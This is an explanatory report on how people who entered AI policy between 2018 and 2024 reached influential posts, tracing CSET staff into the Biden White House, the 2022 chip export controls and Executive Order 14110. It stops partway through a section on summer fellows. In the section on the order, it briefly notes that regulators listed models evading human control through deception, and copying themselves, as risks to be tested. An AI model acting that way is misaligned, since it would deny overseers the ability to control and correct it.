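# Where the people who entered AI policy between 2018 and 2024 ended up

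## Who the early entrants were and how their speed can be measured

AI policy is the work of deciding how a society develops, uses and limits artificial intelligence, from research to the laws, orders and institutions that result. Before about 2018 very few people did it for a living. Over the next six years a few hundred people in the United States and the United Kingdom took it up, many through new fellowships and think tanks. Some soon helped shape presidential orders, export rules, bills and the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Estimates of how fast they rose depend a good deal on the starting point chosen and on who is counted.

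### The field around 2018

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ended 2018 with five full-time researchers and some affiliates. Its director, Allan Dafoe, described the field as "in its infancy". GovAI's website gives its founding date as 2018, but in an advertisement for a training programme, GovAI (2026) counted from its beginnings at Yale in 2016.

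*Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage, lists the places doing serious work on long-term AI policy. He and the advice organisation 80,000 Hours later updated the guide. Brundage called the list nearly comprehensive. Its eight entries are university centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard, three AI developers and two think tanks, with no government body. He thought it unclear where in government such work would best be done, and suggested the defence research agencies or the White House science office. He also guessed, as an insider, that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems; much of the rest dealt with nearer-term matters such as driverless cars and drones.

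By the end of the 2010s, 80,000 Hours was urging Americans to go into government. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) described potential room for hundreds of people. It reported that people who knew government careers expected ambitious entrants to reach influential posts much sooner than the usual ladder allows, while others warned that promotion in government is generally slower than in industry or academia. Both views could be right if they apply to different routes into government.

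In this report, an early entrant is someone whose first paid post mainly about AI policy, in either country, began between 2018 and 2024. A cohort is all the early entrants who entered through the same programme or employer in the same year.

### Four ways in

In a fellowship, an outside body typically pays someone to work in a congressional office, agency or think tank (the host office) for about a year. The key outcome is conversion, when the host office or another part of government hires the fellow into a regular post. TechCongress places technologists in Congress this way, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service began placing fellows in 2022. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs an older scheme that sends scientists into federal agencies. A few of its fellows formed the AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group in 2022, and the group's current leaders work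 at places like the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Fellows at such agencies may spend most of their time on work other than AI, which makes it hard to date their entry into the field.

Think tanks move people into government more slowly. An analyst publishes and briefs officials, and eventually one of those officials needs to hire somebody. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, is the best-known case in Washington. GovAI's 2026 notice advertises links to the National Security Council, the Senate, the Commerce Department and the UK's institute, among others. The notice is weak evidence that GovAI launched anyone's career, because it groups alumni with affiliates and current staff and gives no dates, so some of these people may have worked in government first.

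Political appointees can start near the top of government without working their way up, and they normally leave when the administration does. A US administration fills about 4,000 posts this way, by 80,000 Hours' count, out of some 2.3 million federal employees excluding the postal service. British ministers appoint far fewer people, mostly as special advisers, and occasionally ask an outsider to chair a new body.

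The remaining entrants joined the civil service, some through ordinary competitions. Others came as technical hires, whom agencies can sometimes recruit through a shorter process under special rules, or on secondment, a temporary posting during which the home employer keeps the person on its staff. (Within the US government, lending an employee to another office is called a detail.) In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thanked companies and civil society organisations for offering to second people. Secondees can be working close to a decision within weeks, though they may leave within a year.

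Many people took more than one of these routes, such as a fellowship, then a think tank, then an appointment. Their speed is measured from whichever AI policy post came first.

### How an order, a rule, a bill and an institute get made

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the executive branch. The normal procedure for issuing one dates from an order that President Kennedy issued in 1962. According to Kevin Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), an official writes a first draft, either because the president asked for one or because an agency wants a policy that it cannot impose on other agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) circulates the draft, and agencies commonly send comments through at least three rounds. Justice Department lawyers check its legality, the White House staff secretary makes sure the relevant offices agree, and the president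 signs. Christian Bale, who used to work at OMB, explains in *A Norm Restored* that when agencies disagree, the office defers considerably to the first drafter, who in OMB slang "has the pen". Serious objections go up to senior officials, whose closeness to the president can settle the matter. A junior person therefore has the most influence by writing the first draft or helping whoever does. Junior staff can also have influence in the comment rounds, where agency specialists and lawyers can fight over a single word because it changes what their agency may do. The procedure is not enforceable, and early in Donald Trump's first term the White House kept some drafts from the agencies altogether. A later president can generally revoke the finished order.

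An agency rule carries the force of law because Congress has given the agency power to write it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, and then issues a final text with its reasons. A White House office also reviews significant rules. Anyone may comment, including a first-year analyst at a think tank. Military and foreign affairs rules are exempt from the comment requirement, however, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control agency, relied on that exemption and a second one in export control law for its October 2022 chip rule. Outsiders could comment only once the rule was out. Before that, influence lay with the staff who wrote it and anyone they chose to consult. Much of the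 rule consists of technical thresholds, such as memory chips with 128 layers or more, and a specialist a few years out of graduate school may well know more about these than the official who approves them. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) attributes the difficulty of reaching the bureau's rule-writers over two weeks to their work on the rule.

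Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but staff do much of the work on it. A staffer develops the proposal, and nonpartisan lawyers in the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel put it into statutory language. Use of that office is "nearly universal" in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*. Most bills then stall. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, and the chair picks which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments. A bill that gets through committee still needs floor time, usually the support of 60 senators to end debate, identical text in both chambers, and the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. A fellow in an ordinary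 member's office can therefore help draft a bill fairly easily, but the bill may go no further. A fellow on a committee chair's staff is much better placed to see their work advance, because the chair normally chooses the text for markup, and that text can be a new draft that nobody has introduced.

A UK government institute can be a separate public body or a unit inside a department. Setting up a separate body is slow. Under the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, a department may propose one only as a last resort. It must show that the function needs outside technical expertise, visible political impartiality or independence from ministers, and Cabinet Office and Treasury ministers must approve a fully costed business case before it announces anything. The National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021) counted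 only 24 business cases for new bodies between 2016 and 2020. The official who sketches the options at the start probably has more effect than the one who writes the business case, since the Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) notes that ministers and officials have often made the key decisions by the time that document is final. Ministers made the AI Safety Institute a unit inside the science department, which took about seven months. They announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the institute that November, keeping its research team as the core. Those early hires had little say in whether the institute would exist, but a lot of room to shape what it tested and how.

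### The outcomes that serve as markers

To say that someone "shaped policy" needs a named policy. These are the main ones, with their dates.

- 7 October 2022: the US chip export controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau announced limits on China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment.
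- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- 1 November 2023: the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced that day and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.
- 2 November 2023: the UK AI Safety Institute, by the date in Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025.
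- 2021 to 2024: the main AI bills in Congress. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Senators introduced the CREATE AI Act, for a shared national computing resource, in July 2023 and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put the US institute into statute, in April 2024. Both lapsed when that Congress ended. The UK had no equivalent, and the government left a standalone AI bill out of its programme again in May 2026, as Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, reported.

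### Time to role, prior experience and degree of involvement

A shaping role is a post whose holder decided, drafted or advised on a specific order, rule, institute or law, as shown by some document. Deciding means having the authority to approve, refuse or sign. Drafting means writing some of the text or, for an institute, its plans. Advising covers everything from a formal comment to a phone call. These categories overlap, since the person who drafts an executive order also settles some of the arguments about it. Advising is the easiest to claim and the hardest to test. GovAI's statement that its researchers have given expert input to decision-makers is surely true, but it doesn't show whether any decision changed. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who talked to 80,000 Hours could name something large they had achieved, but the organisation could not vet their stories.

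Time to role is the number of years from a person's first paid AI policy post to their first shaping role. Prior experience is the number of years of government, research or industry work before that first post.

In an invented example, a woman who has spent 15 years in export licensing leaves government in September 2020 to write about AI chips at a think tank. A man with a new master's degree and no work history joins the same think tank that month. In September 2022 the export bureau hires both, her as a senior official who can approve or reject a chip rule and him as an analyst who drafts its technical definitions.

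Each has a time to role of two years, but she had 15 years of prior experience and he had none, so counting from their first jobs of any kind gives 17 years for her and two for him. Her two years were close to a detour, since she already had the contacts and the standing, and the think tank gave her a subject. His two years measure how soon a complete newcomer could get near the text of a rule, which is what someone considering a fellowship would want to know. Their average is also two years, which hides this difference. Her time to role would have been zero if she had stayed in the bureau and taken over the AI chip file in September 2022.

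The year a person entered also affects their measured speed. If both careers had started in 2018 and nothing else had changed, both would have taken four years to reach the same desks for the same rule. Three of the markers above fall within four days in the autumn of 2023, so a 2022 entrant who worked on one of them will look quick beside a 2018 entrant who worked on the same one. Some of that difference only reflects when governments decided to act. Too little time has also passed for the slow risers among the 2024 entrants to have a figure.

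### Who is missing from the public record

Time to role can't be measured for people who left AI policy before finding a role in it, such as someone who took a fellowship in 2021, disliked Washington and went to work for a bank. There is usually no record of them either, because programmes have an incentive to advertise the alumni who stayed. Any average time to role therefore includes only people who found a policy role.

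People in the intelligence agencies and parts of the Pentagon often cannot describe their jobs or name the documents they worked on. The entrants who can be traced therefore come disproportionately from think tanks, Congress and the UK institute, where staff publish under their own names.

Other staff may not claim credit for their work. The bureau's announcement of the chip controls quotes an under secretary and two assistant secretaries but doesn't name the people who wrote the rule. Bills carry the names of members, not staff. Career civil servants in both countries mostly leave public credit to the people they serve, and some of their best work, such as persuading a department to drop a clause, leaves no date or drafter to record. Federal employees in the 80,000 Hours interviews more often said they had done good by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one.

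Omitting people who left makes early entrants look faster and more successful than they were. But omitting staff whose work was classified or uncredited hides some of the group's influence, probably more among the junior people who drafted documents than among the officials who signed them.

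## CSET's first staff, the Biden White House and the chip export controls

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, a think tank on security and new technology. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the launch of CSET on 28 February. By the spring of 2021 several CSET researchers had joined the White House staff, where they worked on the chip export controls of October 2022.

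### What the money was for

CSET was intended from the beginning partly to supply government with people. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists preparing staff and students "for key roles within the policy community" as a goal. By the funder's goal, then, a researcher who left for the White House was a success for CSET, whatever they did there.

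Open Philanthropy also said it worried that useful advice on AI might not be possible yet, and that drawing attention to AI as a security matter might bring on regulation too early. It thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races worse. It said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left.

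CSET's funding grew after Matheny left in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had given it another $8 million that January, and in August added $38.9 million over three years, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, a grant record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. CSET put the increase at $42 million and its total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The two 2021 grants and the earlier one add up to about $102 million, which is consistent with that total. But the 2021 grants alone come to nearly $47 million, so the $42 million figure probably leaves out part of the January grant.

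By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Its researchers wrote about where chips are made, who makes chipmaking equipment, immigration rules and the chip workforce, AI in cyberattacks, and China's AI-powered surveillance. Much of this work described what large datasets showed. CSET also published policy recommendations, and some of the firmest were about semiconductors.

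### Matheny, Chhabra and Khan

Before joining CSET, Jason Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and earlier he worked at Oxford and the World Bank. While at CSET he also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that he moved to the White House in March 2021 with three titles at once. They were in the president's science office and the National Security Council (NSC), the staff that coordinates security policy across departments. He stayed about 15 months. GovConWire's *Jason Matheny to Become RAND Corp President, CEO* (2022) reports that the research organisation RAND named him its next president in June 2022. He started in July, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023)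 that he supplied to a House committee. In September 2023, while running RAND, he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the AI developer Anthropic.

Tarun Chhabra's government career began earlier still. He graduated from Stanford in 2002 and was working for a United Nations panel on security threats at 23, according to CISAC, the Stanford security centre where he wrote his undergraduate thesis. He wrote speeches for the defence secretary from 2013 to 2015 and was a director on President Obama's NSC from 2015 to 2017, according to ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*. He spent part of the Trump years as a fellow at the Brookings Institution and at CSET, which published his *Agile Alliances*, on cooperating with allies over AI, in February 2020. On 8 January 2021 the Biden transition team announced him as the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, Lamar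 Johnson reported for MeriTalk. He later held Matheny's old post as coordinator for technology and national security and then became Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

Saif Khan had no government background. He has a master's degree in physics and a law degree, and he spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, partly at Hewlett-Packard, according to his CSET profile. He was writing about chips for CSET by December 2019. In the spring of 2021 he became a director for technology and national security at the NSC. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory where he held a visiting post, confirms the title. He also advised the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. As counselor to the commerce secretary, he became her main adviser on AI policy, according to his profile at the Institute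 for Progress, the Washington think tank he joined afterwards.

| | Before CSET | At CSET | First shaping role | Time to role | Next employer outside government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Director of IARPA | Founding director, January 2019 | White House, March 2021 | About 2 years | RAND |
| Chhabra | Pentagon and NSC, 2013–2017 | Senior fellow by February 2020 | NSC, January 2021 | 1 to 2 years | Anthropic |
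| Khan | 10 years as a lawyer | Research fellow by December 2019 | NSC, spring 2021 | 1 to 2 years | Institute for Progress |

The three men took about the same time to reach their roles but brought different experience. Matheny had run a federal agency. Chhabra returned to a council where he had already served, under a president whose senior foreign policy staff he knew well. Khan was the nearest to a newcomer, but he had ten years of professional work behind him and a physicist's grasp of a subject that few lawyers understood. All three benefited from timing, because CSET opened two years before a change of president and its staff had time to publish before the new administration needed to hire.

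Chris McGuire, a career civil servant, reached the same office without working at CSET. He spent a decade at the State Department, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and led research for the national security commission on which Matheny sat. Under Biden he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the NSC.

### Where the rest of the first staff went

The best small sample is the founding team that Open Philanthropy listed in 2019, Matheny and seven others. Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer joined the Biden administration. Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, later worked on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Sulmeyer became the NSC's senior director for cybersecurity. Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, succeeded Matheny as director, and Tessa Baker, the head of operations, was CSET's spokesperson in October 2023. There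 is no sign that Helen Toner, William Hannas or James Baker, a former military appeals judge, took a government post in those years, or that anyone on the list went straight from CSET to a company.

Three of the eight joined the Biden administration, which is an impressive rate for a two-year-old organisation. But five of the eight had already worked in government, including two of those three (Matheny and Sulmeyer), who were at CSET between government jobs. CSET may not have been Sulmeyer's main job in that period, since CISAC's notice of his appointment lists his previous jobs at Harvard and the Pentagon but not CSET. Open Philanthropy also named only some of the founding team, and probably picked the most impressive people.

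A wider count gives a lower share, about one in eight. At least seven CSET people worked in the executive branch. Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and Sulmeyer left CSET, while Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson went on temporary terms. Hunt was seconded to the Commerce Department as a policy adviser, according to CSET, and Peterson was a fellow at the State Department. The share is calculated from the 50-odd staff of 2021 plus the five who had left. The count of seven is a minimum because CSET said in 2021 that other former staff were working in Congress and elsewhere in government, and that current staff held fellowships in both branches, but it did not name them or give a number. The denominator is also too small, since it leaves out everyone who resigned before 2021 and took a less newsworthy job. Another person who moved on, Remco Zwetsloot, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

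Between an eighth and three-eighths of the first staff worked in the executive branch, and most of the others whose later jobs are known stayed in think tanks. Hardly any went straight to companies. Chhabra joined Anthropic after four years in the White House.

### How the October 2022 controls came about

The United States had tried narrower restrictions for years. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the Chinese military bought them through shell companies, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers argued that goods that never passed through the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded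 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods made anywhere with the help of American technology. That stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling to Huawei. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to hold back the most advanced chipmaking machines made by ASML, a Dutch company.

The legal instrument was therefore in place before anyone from CSET joined the government. CSET's researchers identified where using it would hurt. In December 2019 CSET published a memo on the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, the stages that a few firms in the United States and allied countries dominate. Papers on AI chips and chipmaking equipment followed during 2020. In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) brought the argument together and included a section on the security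 benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. Others at CSET found that the Chinese military relied on American technology for its AI chips.

These papers match the later controls on chipmaking machines better than the controls on chips. CSET's chip researchers wanted China to keep depending on the democracies for its best chips, which naturally meant withholding the machines China would need to make its own while still selling it many of the chips. They also favoured some controls on advanced chips and recommended acting with allies. The Biden administration was harsher in 2022, when it cut off the leading AI chips for every buyer in China and went ahead before the allies had agreed.

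The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened in between, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. During the transition, the incoming staff already had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. The staff later extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to bind companies in other countries. President Biden told them to keep the controls narrow, though on competition with China in general he told his team to "go for the jugular". He had approved the plan by early 2022.

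The administration then waited while American negotiators tried to bring in Japan and the Netherlands, where the other essential toolmakers are. It stopped waiting partly because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip so far, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. The other reason was that in August 2022 China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with large military exercises around the island, which a former official said "clarified" the need for speed. That month officials told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. On 16 September Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, and the full rule came out on 7 October.

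The chip part of the rule required a licence for any chip that performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data speed matters because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. A fast chip for a games console exchanges data too slowly to be covered, so its maker could still sell it to China. Officials said they would presume against granting licences, which made the requirement close to a ban. The equipment part covered machines for making logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres or below and the more advanced kinds of memory. Another part covered components that China might use to build such machines itself.

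### How much of the rule was theirs

Official records show that these people held the posts, but little else. Matheny's biography says he led White House policy on technology and national security but does not mention export controls. The evidence for what they did in those posts comes mainly from The Wire China, many of whose interviewees spoke anonymously.

The evidence is strongest for Chhabra. Several former officials called him a key architect of the policy who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. One of them came from the Commerce Department, which issued the rule and could have been expected to claim the credit. Khan, by the same account, helped design the controls. Matheny is listed among the CSET alumni who turned their ideas into a plan, but nobody describes anything specific he did, and he had left for RAND three months before the rule appeared.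 Under the definitions used here, Chhabra and Khan helped draft the policy, at least in outline, while Matheny is documented only as having advised on it.

No public source names the people who wrote the text or chose the figures of 300 and 600. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security had to turn the plan into a rule, and Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, defended it publicly at CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Thomas Krueger, an export control director at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, formulated and coordinated policy on exports of AI and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. He began under Trump, and his profile mentions no link to CSET. McGuire came through the civil service and the commission.

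Slesinger filled some of the gaps with guesswork in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, first published in December 2022. He described a small team, probably in the White House, with strong protection from above, and said he had no inside knowledge. Later reporting suggests he guessed well, but his article is not evidence of who did what.

It is harder to say whether the controls would have come without CSET. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the national security commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question. The two were not independent, since Matheny ran CSET and sat on the commission, which recommended chip controls in its 2021 report. The precedents from Trump's first term, Sullivan's own enthusiasm and the support of both parties in Congress weigh against a large role for CSET. Chhabra had spent years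 on Obama's NSC and might well have returned there from Brookings without joining CSET. The chip rules would probably have been tightened somewhat in any case. CSET probably made more difference to how soon the administration had a technically competent plan, and to its focus on equipment.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico article, quoted the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who compared Open Philanthropy's grants to the former Google executive Eric Schmidt's practice of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". CSET answered that it chooses its own research projects and recommendations. The export controls don't fit well with the theory that Open Philanthropy steered policy through its grantees. It had warned in 2019 against pursuing technological superiority for its own sake, but former CSET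 staff then helped write a policy that Sullivan explained as an effort to gain the largest possible lead.

### The controls since 2022

The Biden administration kept tightening the chip controls for two years. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to adopt controls of their own, though theirs stayed looser. Nvidia designed two modified chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and Commerce banned their sale there in October 2023. Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something close to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies overruled it. Later rules covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and then exports of AI chips to most of the world (the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025). Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the bureau, said officials set the limits using the information they had and had to keep revising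 them as it changed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a "continuous churn" that left observers struggling to follow the rules.

Nvidia's revenue from China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster.

The second Trump administration broke up much of the office that had produced the policy. In April 2025 the president fired David Feith, who held Chhabra's old post as senior director, and the administration later closed the directorate. The State Department closed its technology envoy's office in July. The export control bureau lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on policy and licences. Commerce withdrew the diffusion rule in May. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. Later in 2025 it approved the H200,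 which is more powerful than the H100 that the 2022 controls had targeted. By November 2026 the government was charging 25% on such sales, according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

In August 2025 Trump had also suggested that he might allow sales of a cut-down version of the B300, a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Khan said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese firms could make up for each chip's weaker performance by buying more. The administration never approved Blackwell sales. Feith testified in June 2026 that the ban on the most advanced chips was still official policy, but complained of "drift" in the rules and their enforcement. He also pointed out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had called limited access to advanced chips the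 main constraint on their AI ambitions. However, a study that The Indian Express reported in November 2026 found numerical traces in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

In April 2026 members of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee proposed wider controls on chipmaking equipment, according to CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls again with an interim rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also requires overseas data centres to check their customers more closely, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad that they could not buy at home. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reported that Commerce, in an unusual note, attributed the drafting to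 the Treasury and the NSC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused Commerce of holding up stricter controls.

A day after the rule came out, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the long-time chief executive who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had been forced out the week before. Nvidia could still sell the H20 and H200 to approved Chinese buyers, but Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips remained off limits.

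## Executive Order 14110 and the people who worked on it

Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding staff, went to the White House in 2021 and stayed for all four years of the Biden administration. By the end he was special adviser on AI, coordinating the government's AI work. The broadest piece of that work was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, a year after the chip controls. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. *By the Numbers*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), divides the order more finely, into 150 requirements.

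### What the order required

A president can instruct agencies, but he can put duties on companies only under a power that Congress has granted. Most of the order therefore assigned tasks to agencies. The main exception applied to developers of the largest AI models and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make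 biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

Companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over events and a model's ability to copy itself.

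The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Commerce could change these thresholds. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Senate testimony given six weeks before the order, RAND scientist Alstott (2023) estimated that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than any AI system had used, so the duty applied mainly to future models. The reporting rules did not let officials stop a release, and a company that reported alarming test results had met its obligation.

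Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, and gave the Energy Department the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had 150 days to report on AI and bank security. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security each had 180 days to try out AI for finding flaws in government software. Other parts of the order dealt with workers, privacy, civil rights, labels for AI-generated content and the hiring of AI specialists.

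### How the White House drafted it

Biden himself pushed for the order. At one meeting he watched ChatGPT compose lyrics in the style of Bruce Springsteen. Before the meeting ended, he reminded his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, and his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, that AI should be a top priority, according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings before the drafting began. The Cabinet discussed AI twice, as did the president's science advisory council, and Biden questioned technology executives and civil society groups himself. Zients recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

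Barack Obama also helped draft the policy, aides told ABC News (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). He and Biden discussed it by phone and over lunch in June 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, and he joined conversations with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser.

Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing. The order builds on earlier work on these concerns, including the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles that Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped write in the Biden White House, and NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks. The safety provisions drew on other people, so someone who claims to have shaped "the order" may have shaped only part of it.

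On the Thursday before the signing, Biden went through the final text with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. His attention probably gave the drafting staff more leverage, because an agency with an objection had to take it to officials he had already told to hurry. None of these accounts names who wrote the first draft.

### Buchanan and Collins

Buchanan began as a scholar of cybersecurity. After a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, he started teaching at Georgetown in the autumn of 2018, according to McGee (2018) in *The Intersection of New Technology and International Security*. Within months he was on CSET's founding team, where he ran its project on cybersecurity and AI while still teaching, according to the Wilson Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He had testified to Congress but had not worked in government.

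Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House in 2021. Buchanan was a director for technology and national security at the NSC, as was Saif Khan, and then special adviser, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. After leaving in 2025, he became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, in a post named after the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* lists the professorship and describes his White House job as coordinating the administration's actions on AI.

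If the AI order was his first shaping role, he took more than four and a half years to reach it, counting from CSET's launch in February 2019. But the news site Semafor called him one of the key architects of the chip export limits, which would shorten that to between two and three and a half years. Either way, he was much closer to a newcomer than Matheny or Chhabra. He also rose further on AI itself than either of them during those years because he stayed. Unlike Matheny, he was still in the administration when ChatGPT made AI a matter for the president.

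The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny hired Buchanan. Buchanan was on secondment from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Critics see a conflict of interest because Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had paid for most of CSET, had also invested in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

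The records weaken part of the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time in the White House. The objection to how he was chosen remains. Matheny hired from the think tank he had just been running, which one donor had made possible. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them.

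Tantum Collins came from industry, where he spent five years at Google DeepMind. He then became assistant director for technology policy in the White House science office, and later handled AI issues at the NSC with the same director's title as Buchanan. He now runs an AI research start-up, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. The profile gives no dates and doesn't mention the order. If he was an NSC director for AI in 2023, he almost certainly commented on drafts, because the order assigned several jobs to the national security adviser, but this is an inference. It is also unclear whether his DeepMind years count as AI policy work, so no time to role can be given for him.

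### A summer fellow at the budget office

In November 2023, two weeks after the signing, Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* announced that the first Tech Ethics & Policy fellows had "helped develop the White House executive order on AI". The programme gives students summer jobs in Washington, and its first cohort had nine graduate fellows. The announcement profiles three of them, only one of whom worked on the order.

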